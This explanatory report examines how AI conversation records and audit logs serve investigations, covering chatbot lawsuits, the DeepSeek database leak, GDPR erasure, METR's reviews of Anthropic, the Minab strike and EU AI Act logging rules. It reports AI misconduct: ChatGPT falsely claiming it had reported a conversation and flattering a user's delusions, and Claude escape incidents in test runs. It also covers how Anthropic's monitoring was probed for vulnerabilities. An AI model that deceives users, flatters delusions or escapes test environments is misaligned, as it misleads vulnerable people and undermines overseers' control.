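In lawsuits that blame a chatbot for suicide, delusion or violence, the stored conversation is usually the main evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. By their count, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that the parents had quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI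 gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Both sides' counts could be correct, and a court can weigh them only by reading the exchanges in order.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had made a major mathematical discovery. When he realised this was false, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it said it had done so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the transcript, and OpenAI told him that ChatGPT could not make such reports. He also ran classifiers on a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages and found that more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. Adler could do this from outside OpenAI because Brooks had kept a full copy of the conversation. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

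The family of Suzanne Adams had less evidence. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged his belief that people were plotting against him. Her estate sued OpenAI in December and alleged that the company had refused to provide the complete chats. The videos contain only what Soelberg chose to publish, and OpenAI held the rest of the record.

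These cases are a strong argument for keeping conversations, but not necessarily for having the provider keep everyone's. ChatGPT lets users download their own history, and a provider could store a hash of each reply so that a court could check whether a user's copy was genuine. This would have been enough for Brooks. It would not help a family whose child had deleted the chats, because the provider would have only the hash. A company cannot honour every deletion and guarantee that a bereaved family will find the evidence. It therefore has to decide in advance which chats, if any, it will keep for longer after its software detects a serious risk, and tell users what it has decided.

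### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek became famous worldwide in January 2025, when its chatbot app topped the download charts. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked its defences from the outside. They listed the public web addresses under DeepSeek's domain and scanned them for open ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Two addresses had unusual open ports that led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies use to search large volumes of logs quickly.

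The database did not require a password. ClickHouse has a web page for running SQL queries, and Wiz used it to list the database's tables. One table, log_stream, held more than a million entries dating from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's services, and details of how its internal systems worked.

Wiz published its findings on 29 January, after DeepSeek had closed the database. Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that DeepSeek closed it in less than an hour, but that other people had probably found it too because it was so easy to find. Wiz did not report evidence that anyone else had taken the data.

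This was a debugging log, and it would have been poor evidence in an investigation. According to Wiz, a visitor had full control over the database, so an intruder might have altered or deleted entries as well as read them. A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere could have exposed any changes, but it would not have helped the users whose chats had leaked. The secret keys did not need to be in the log. Software can remove passwords and keys from a log entry before saving it, and an investigator loses almost nothing, since a short label is enough to show which key a program used.

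### Keeping less of each conversation

A company can keep metadata longer than content. For each reply, it might keep the time, model version, configuration and any warnings from its safety software for several years, but delete the text after a few weeks. In the Raine case, such a record could still have shown that the software flagged 377 messages, and when, but not whether ChatGPT responded to them well. Metadata can also be sensitive. An entry showing that a named customer set off a self-harm warning at 3 a.m. needs nearly as much protection as the message.

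Short retention works better if the company can suspend it for particular records. When a complaint or lawsuit arrives, the company places a legal hold on the relevant chats, moving them to separate storage and exempting only them from scheduled deletion. OpenAI keeps its preserved chats this way, and says only a small, audited legal and security team can open them. A hold cannot recover chats already deleted, so a bank would do well to base its retention period on how long its customers usually take to complain.

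A company also needs software that can apply a hold to one account, one date range or one model version. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' articles, which the publishers now dispute. Four months later, the court ordered it to preserve nearly everything.

A company can make deletion more reliable by encrypting each user's chats with a separate key and storing the keys apart from the chats. Destroying a user's key makes every copy of that user's chats unreadable, including copies in backups and unalterable storage. Investigators cannot recover the text after that either, so a legal hold has to cover the keys as well. While the key exists, encryption does not protect the chats from a court order or a dishonest employee. Searching many users' chats also becomes slower because the software has to decrypt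 each user's history first.

Access rules can limit who reads the chats that remain. Most staff might see only metadata, while a few could open a conversation with a case number and a colleague's approval. The system would log each viewing, preferably where the staff it monitors cannot edit the record. These restrictions slow investigations and can block access to evidence. Anthropic's privacy controls, for example, kept its engineers from examining conversations they needed to trace the faults in Claude in August 2025. An emergency procedure, with review afterwards, would reduce the delay.

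### Samples and summaries

A random sample of chats can show how common a problem is without anyone keeping them all. The publishers' lower estimate, 0.001 per cent, is one conversation in 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 relevant chats, enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly 14 per cent. A sample of 100,000 would contain one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A sample therefore has to be very large to measure rare harms. Random samples are also nearly useless for individual complaints. If a bank keeps a random 1 per cent of its chats, it has a 1 per cent chance of having the one that a particular customer complains about.

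Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, summarises large numbers of conversations so that staff do not have to read them. It works in stages:

1. Claude notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, again without personal details.
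4. The system discards groups that come from too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.
5. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were already known, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that was producing spam for search engines. Reading the chats one at a time would have missed the network, because no single conversation looked like a violation.

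The rule that discards small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare events. If BankGPT recommended an unsuitable mortgage to one customer, the conversation would disappear into a large group about mortgages. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the 94 per cent may overstate how well the method works. Somebody also has to keep the original chats until the analysis has run. Clio is good for deciding what to investigate, but an investigator would then need some of the original conversations.

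### Why a plain hash does not hide an identity number

Replacing a sensitive value with its hash doesn't make it anonymous when there are few possible values, though companies often assume it does. A hash function can't be reversed, but an attacker can hash every possible value and compare each result with the log. A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most one billion possibilities. Trying them all takes at most 100 seconds at ten million hashes a second, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second.

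| What the log stores | What an attacker who has the log must do |
|---|---|
| Plain hash of the number | Make a billion guesses once, which reveals every customer's number |
| Hash of the number and a random value stored beside it | Make up to a billion guesses for each customer |
| Hash of the number and a long secret key stored elsewhere | Steal the key |

The random value in the second row, called a salt, slows the attacker but does not stop them. The third method is much safer and still lets the company tell that two entries concern the same customer. The codes that brokers send to the Consolidated Audit Trail in place of social security numbers would be open to this attack if they were plain hashes.

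The hash of a message has the same weakness if the message is short or predictable. Suppose a log stores the hash of "My income is $54,000 a year". An attacker who knows the form of the sentence can try every plausible income in a fraction of a second. A long, unusual message is practically impossible to guess, but someone who already has a copy can use the hash to confirm that the customer sent it.

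### GDPR erasure and unalterable logs

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. A log that nobody can alter seems incompatible with these rules, because if a company removes one customer's message from a hash chain, the remaining entries no longer verify.

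European regulators have mostly addressed this problem in guidance on blockchains, which are also built to resist changes. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines for comment. It warned that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying its technology makes compliance impossible. It advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection principles, and noted that data can still be personal after it is encrypted or hashed. The same reasoning should apply to a company's unalterable log, where the problem is easier to fix because one organisation controls the log.

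The usual solution is to chain only hashes and store the messages separately, as the logging system aiAuthZ does. To prevent guessing, the system can hash each message together with a long random value and keep that value with the message. If the customer asks for deletion, the company deletes both, and nobody can recover the message from its hash, even if the message was only a nine-digit number.

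In 2018, France's regulator, the CNIL, said that destroying the secret values or keys could make data practically inaccessible, with an effect close to erasure, but it did not say that this was legally equivalent to erasure. The company also has to deal with the other data in the log. If each entry carries a customer number, the entries remain linked to that customer until the company deletes the table that connects numbers to names. Even then, a distinctive pattern of times and places might identify the customer.

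Exceptions to the right to erasure include data that a company must keep under EU or member state law and data it needs for legal claims. An American court order does not fit the first exception, which may be why the October 2025 agreement released OpenAI from keeping European chats. On whether the original order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its own privacy standards.

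A company that builds an audit trail before any law requires one cannot use the first exception either. The second helps more once a dispute has begun or is likely, but it would be hard to apply to every conversation that might later matter. The company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which means weighing its reasons for keeping the data against the customer's privacy and responding if the customer objects. A bank could defend keeping the version and configuration behind each mortgage answer for years much more easily than keeping every word its customers typed.

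## Who can see the records: METR's reviews of Anthropic and the Minab strike

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, study internal company records. A few months earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic held the records that METR wanted and could decide how much to show. The US military and its contractors probably hold many of the records that could explain the strike.

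### What Anthropic showed METR

On 20 October, METR published the first of its autumn reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

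An appendix to the public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, with software that reviews activity afterwards and controls that block some actions in advance. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

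METR's staff saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, unreleased models' benchmark scores, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

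METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Internal version of the risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
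| Anthropic's powers | Veto the review or redact any of it | Decline requests and redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

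Anthropic's reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but it would not justify withholding them from a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality.

The private version of the risk report also showed how much a small difference in wording can matter. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

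Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two as its threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

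### Findings that needed old records

A claim that the pace of progress has doubled depends on a record of the earlier pace. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Using this index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

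The calculation depends on which dates are used. Suppose staff began using one model on 1 January, the next model scores 12 points higher, and the earlier pace was one point a month. If staff got the new model on 1 July, the gain took six months and the pace has doubled to two points a month. An outsider who knows only that the company launched it on 1 September would calculate that the gain took eight months, a pace of 1.5 points a month. Brinsa reports that METR therefore dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. This also allowed it to include models the company never released.

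A company that has kept an old model's weights can run a missing benchmark later, but it needs a deployment log or a message sent at the time to establish when staff first used the model. According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models make that hard to maintain.

The earlier figures may be unreliable. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Good records of how Anthropic ran its earlier tests could help show which explanation is right.

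The evidence on how much AI speeds up individual employees is much weaker. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The survey's analysis had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Employees can't now time the work they did before they had these tools. Timing a sample of routine tasks every few months would have taken little effort and given METR measurements, which are more reliable than employees' memories.

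The clearest benefit came from stored transcripts, which let Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched its past test runs for escapes by Claude and found three incidents, none earlier than April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

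Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but four are too few to show how many the search might miss, and the reviewer was a version of the model under investigation. Anthropic could discover the January incident seven months later because it had kept the transcripts. With a reliable list of which test environments could reach the internet, it would probably have found the incident sooner.

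### Access that depends on consent

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared the arrangement to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

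METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used free tokens. It has also criticised the company repeatedly, saying in May that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The ties evidently don't prevent criticism, although they could soften it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, whereas a bank cannot choose which of its supervisor's requests to refuse. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would not need Anthropic's consent, but it could obtain only records the company had kept.

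### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed about 120 children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

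Public information about AI's role comes from the press. Newsweek reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review, which also lists staffing cuts as a cause. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than the findings he describes, which include AI as one of several contributing factors. "Over-reliance" is also a criticism of how people used a system, and does not establish that the system malfunctioned or which model it was using.

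Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Amodei's statement leaves open the possibility that the military or Palantir holds a complete record that Anthropic has no right to see. If the press accounts of the Pentagon review are correct, its investigators found enough in logs, interviews or both to judge how far staff had relied on AI. Amodei's point about human decisions also leaves the central question open. An officer may have approved the target after studying recent images of the site, or after glancing at a recommendation based on old ones.

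### How the records divide

A developer may know little about how a customer uses its model, sometimes at the customer's request. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores neither the prompts nor the answers, usually with exceptions for legal duties or suspected misuse. Some of OpenAI's business customers had such terms, so the court's order to preserve ChatGPT conversations did not cover them. The customer can still store every exchange, but if it doesn't, there may be no copy.

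Classified networks separate the developer from its model more completely. They have no open connection to the internet, so the developer's usual monitoring may not reach them, and the developer's staff need security clearance to read the logs. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that Claude would be available through Palantir's software on a network accredited for secret data. It is not public whether Maven used that arrangement on the day of the strike, or what terms, if any, the contracts set for retaining records.

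In a system with this division of labour, the records would typically fall into three groups:

| Organisation | What it would normally hold | What it might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hashes of the model versions it delivered, training records, test results | Users' prompts, the answers and the targets |
| Contractor | System prompt, connected tools, user accounts, action logs | How reliable the intelligence was, and what officers did with the answers |
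| Military | Images and their dates, target reviews, approvals, strike reports | Changes to the model or its configuration |

Each organisation could truthfully say that its own records show no fault. The contractor's log might show that the software correctly retrieved the image it had on file, while only the military's records showed that the image was years out of date.

### What would let an investigator join them

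The organisations first need a shared identifier. The military's system could give each proposed target a random number, which the contractor's software would attach to every request about that target. The military would record the same number with the images, reviews and approval. An investigator could then start from a strike and ask each organisation for its entries under that number, much as regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow a share order from one firm to the next. The developer might never receive the number, and could learn nothing about the target from it because it is random.

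Matching the records by time would be far less reliable. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. If the contractor's clock and the military's differed by two minutes, an investigator could easily connect a request to the wrong target.

Signed references would help an investigator check records without pooling them. The developer could sign a list of hashes for the model versions it delivered to the classified network. The investigator would then hash the model on the network and compare the result with the list, without showing the developer any prompts. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider could return a signed hash of each request and answer for the customer to keep. The provider would store nothing, but an investigator could later confirm that the customer's copy was genuine.

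The parties also have to agree on access before anything goes wrong. Their contracts could name who may investigate, which events pause the deletion of records, and who supplies staff with the necessary clearance. In July METR published proposals for outside investigations of AI agents that violate people's intentions, covering the questions to answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings. An inspector general or cleared congressional staff would be more likely than a non-profit to investigate a military strike, but it would be worth giving them METR's right to disclose that material was missing and that a conclusion depended on it. The public could then learn how far to trust a finding without seeing classified evidence.

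Linking these records creates a security risk, since an enemy who stole them would learn how the military chooses targets. The links should therefore stay on the classified network, with only version hashes held outside it.

With the joined records and the original model, an investigator could test whether the old image led the system to recommend the strike. They could repeat the request about the target many times, first with the old image and then with a current one. If the system recommended the strike only with the old image, the outdated intelligence would be the likelier cause. If it did so with both, the investigator would need to examine the model, its instructions and the other intelligence. They would still have to ask the officers whether they had checked the recommendation, and whether they had time to.

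## The EU's postponed logging rules, and whether to build early or wait

Investigators can combine only the records that organisations have kept. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, will require providers and deployers of some AI systems to keep logs. Many of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the start to December 2027. Companies that had prepared for the August deadline therefore had their logs built more than a year before the law required them.

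### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The logging rules apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. BankGPT, the invented mortgage assistant, would probably fall outside the high-risk class if it only answered questions, but inside it if the bank used it to assess customers' creditworthiness.

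The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and check how it is operating.

For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields to log. It does not mention the model version, the text of an exchange or protection against tampering, so each provider has to work out which of these its log needs. Logs for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use a log with only these fields to examine a false match but not a missed one, because it would leave out inputs that matched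 nobody.

Two other articles determine who must keep the logs. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
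| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, monitor the system and report serious incidents | The same |

Control of the logs depends on where the system runs. If a recruiter uses CV-screening software on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls them. If the recruiter installs the software on its own machines, the recruiter probably does. The provider must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* points out.

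A company that only supplies the underlying model is not the provider of the finished high-risk system, so Article 19 does not bind it. Article 25 requires the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. They could use that agreement to settle who stores the identifier of the model version behind each answer.

Six months is short for many disputes. A mortgage complaint may take longer to arrive, and the bank would have to argue that the system's purpose justifies keeping the logs longer. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, overrides both articles and may require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after its release. An authority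 that opened an investigation in the third year could therefore find documentation of the system's design but no logs of what the system did.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind BankGPT, can perform many kinds of task. Its provider has had duties under the Act since August 2025. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including where the data came from and how much computing power it used, and show this to authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. In addition, it must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also document and report serious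 incidents.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's briefing, says the amendment did not suspend or defer any of these duties. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But the duties concern the model as its developer made it, so the documentation would not show what the model told a particular customer.

### Why the dates moved

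The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. The final text was adopted on 29 June 2026, giving companies five weeks' notice that the August date would not apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year.

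According to the regulation, the rules were postponed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the rules were late. The regulation's warning that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs is plausible, because a company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose) is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without such a standard, the company has to show for itself that its logs are good enough.

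Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and describes what an AI system's logging should be able to do, while prEN 18229-1 is European and addresses the Act directly. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had become a final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a listing for the European edition of that standard, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin.

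The contents page of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists topics that the Act leaves open: choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, protecting the logs, and privacy. The draft relies on three other documents that were also unfinished and, according to its cover, may change without notice. A company could reasonably use it as a checklist in 2026, but it would be unwise to copy the details into software that is expensive to change.

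### What a company that built for August 2026 gained or wasted

The amendment changed the dates of the logging duties but not their substance. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same requirements under the new dates. A provider whose system could already log the relevant events therefore still has the kind of system the law will require.

Some of its other work may have been unnecessary. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer that had treated such a feature as high-risk may have prepared for rules that will not apply to that feature. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized can now use the simplified technical documentation that the Act already allowed for smaller ones, so some of the longer documents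 they drafted are redundant.

The amendment takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act and leaves it to the EU's separate machinery law. But it also requires the Commission to add matching requirements to that law, including those on logging, by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that built logs for its machines has probably lost little, while one that paid for advice on proving compliance with the AI Act may have to pay again. For other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing safety law gives equal protection and some of the Act's requirements, possibly including logging, can be relaxed.

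The early builder also has to hold its logs for 16 months without the legal basis it expected under the GDPR. It cannot cite the duties in Articles 19 and 26 as its reason for holding personal data until they apply, so it will usually have to rely on its legitimate interests instead.

In return, a vendor that builds early has evidence about its system from August 2026 onwards. Suppose the CV-screening software rejects an applicant in October 2026 and she alleges discrimination in February 2027. A vendor that began logging in August and keeps its logs for six months can retrieve the events behind her rejection. One that waited for the new date may have only the February version of the software and no way to establish how it behaved in October.

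Logs may also matter to companies that hope to avoid the rules. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the new date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. To rely on this exemption, a provider would need to show when it released the system and that it has not significantly changed the design since. Dated records of versions and configurations are the obvious evidence. The exemption may not last long for AI products that change often, as GPT-4o did five times in under a year.

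Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* advises companies not to "stand down on compliance planning", and Steptoe gives similar advice. Law firms sell help with compliance, so this advice is to be expected. Whether a company should follow it depends partly on how much more adding the logs later would cost.

### Evidence on the cost of a retrofit

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, by Tim Menzies and three colleagues, examines the belief that software bugs become harder to fix with time. It first traces the belief through the literature, where nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook or related work. One later report listed nine sources for its figures, but only one used data from real projects, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

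The researchers then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them small or medium-sized. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. A defect from the coding phase took a median of 10 minutes to fix in code review and 13 minutes in system testing. For defects in the requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 24 in system testing, but the increase was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for defects introduced during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a review of the requirements and 24 minutes if they remained until developers tested individual units of code.

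Fix times varied so widely that the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. It is better evidence against the 100-fold increases in the older literature than against a doubling. Claims that adding audit trails late costs ten or a hundred times as much still need data to support them.

Adding a logging call to existing code is much like fixing a defect, so the study gives some reason to think this part of a retrofit need not cost much more later. Other parts of a retrofit are less like fixing a defect. The study's data end before the software reaches customers, whereas a company usually retrofits logs to a live product. Menzies and colleagues also accept that early decisions about a system's architecture, such as whether every service passes along a shared identifier, may be too expensive to reverse.

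The amount of work also grows differently, because a company without data lineage creates more unlabelled tables every week, while one coding error may remain one error for years. A developer can still correct an old defect, but nobody can log an event that has already passed, and the study did not measure that kind of loss.

Neither of the large retrofits in privacy and finance provides the missing ratio. Meta's $8 billion covers a whole privacy programme, and the Consolidated Audit Trail cost more than estimated largely because trading volumes grew.

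### What the GDPR did to firms' data costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates the running cost of a data law more precisely, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms' data storage had fallen by about 26 per cent relative to the US firms', and their computation by about 15 per cent.

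To turn this into a cost, the researchers modelled how firms combine data with computation and found that firms cannot easily replace one with the other. They then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the change in each firm's mix. The average increase was 22.4 per cent, ranging from 15.3 per cent in manufacturing to 28.1 per cent in software.

Total costs rose much less, because data accounts for only 23 per cent of firms' combined spending on data and computation, which is a small part of the cost of most products. Variable production costs rose by an estimated 0.08 per cent in manufacturing, 0.16 per cent in services and 0.62 per cent in software. Across the EU firms in these industries, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

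These figures cover all the GDPR's effects on the cost of data, including security and deletion requests, and do not separate out record-keeping. They exclude multinationals and one-off expenses such as rebuilding a database. Demirer and colleagues also do not compare firms that prepared early with those that prepared late. Their estimate is therefore better evidence of the cost of holding records under a privacy law than of the cost of a retrofit.

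### When building early pays

A company can set out the choice as a comparison of expected costs. It needs seven quantities:

- *c*, the cost of building the logs now
- *T*, the number of years before a rule would apply
- *k*, the yearly cost of holding the records, including the risk of a breach
- *p*, the probability that a rule will apply to the company
- *m*, the share of the early work that will fit the rule
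- *r*, the cost of a full retrofit
- *L*, the expected loss during those years from events the company could not reconstruct without the logs

A company that builds now pays *c*, plus *k* for each of *T* years. If the rule arrives, it must also redo whatever does not fit. Assuming that the part that fits saves the same share of a retrofit, this costs (1 − *m*)*r*, and the company has to pay it with probability *p*. Its expected cost is

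c + Tk + p(1 − m)r

A company that waits pays for a full retrofit with probability *p* and bears the loss from missing records, so its expected cost is

pr + L

Building early is cheaper when the first amount is less than the second. Subtracting p(1 − m)r from both sides leaves

c + Tk < pmr + L

The left side is what the company spends on logging early, and the right side is the sum of the retrofit work and losses it expects to avoid.

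Suppose, using invented numbers, that building now costs €100,000 and holding the records costs €20,000 a year for two years. The company thinks a rule has a 60 per cent chance of applying to it, expects half of its early work to fit that rule, and would pay €400,000 for a full retrofit. The left side is €100,000 + 2 × €20,000 = €140,000. The expected saving on the retrofit is 0.6 × 0.5 × €400,000 = €120,000. Building early therefore pays only if *L* exceeds €20,000. A 1 per cent chance of a dispute in which missing logs would cost the company €2 million is enough to break even.

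So even with a retrofit that costs four times as much, the law alone does not justify building early in this example. The result is sensitive to the guesses:

| Change to the example | Early building pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A retrofit costs no more than building now (*r* = 1) | 1.1 |
| A retrofit costs three times as much (*r* = 3) | 0.5 |
| The rule has a 30 per cent chance of applying (*p* = 0.3) | 0.8 |
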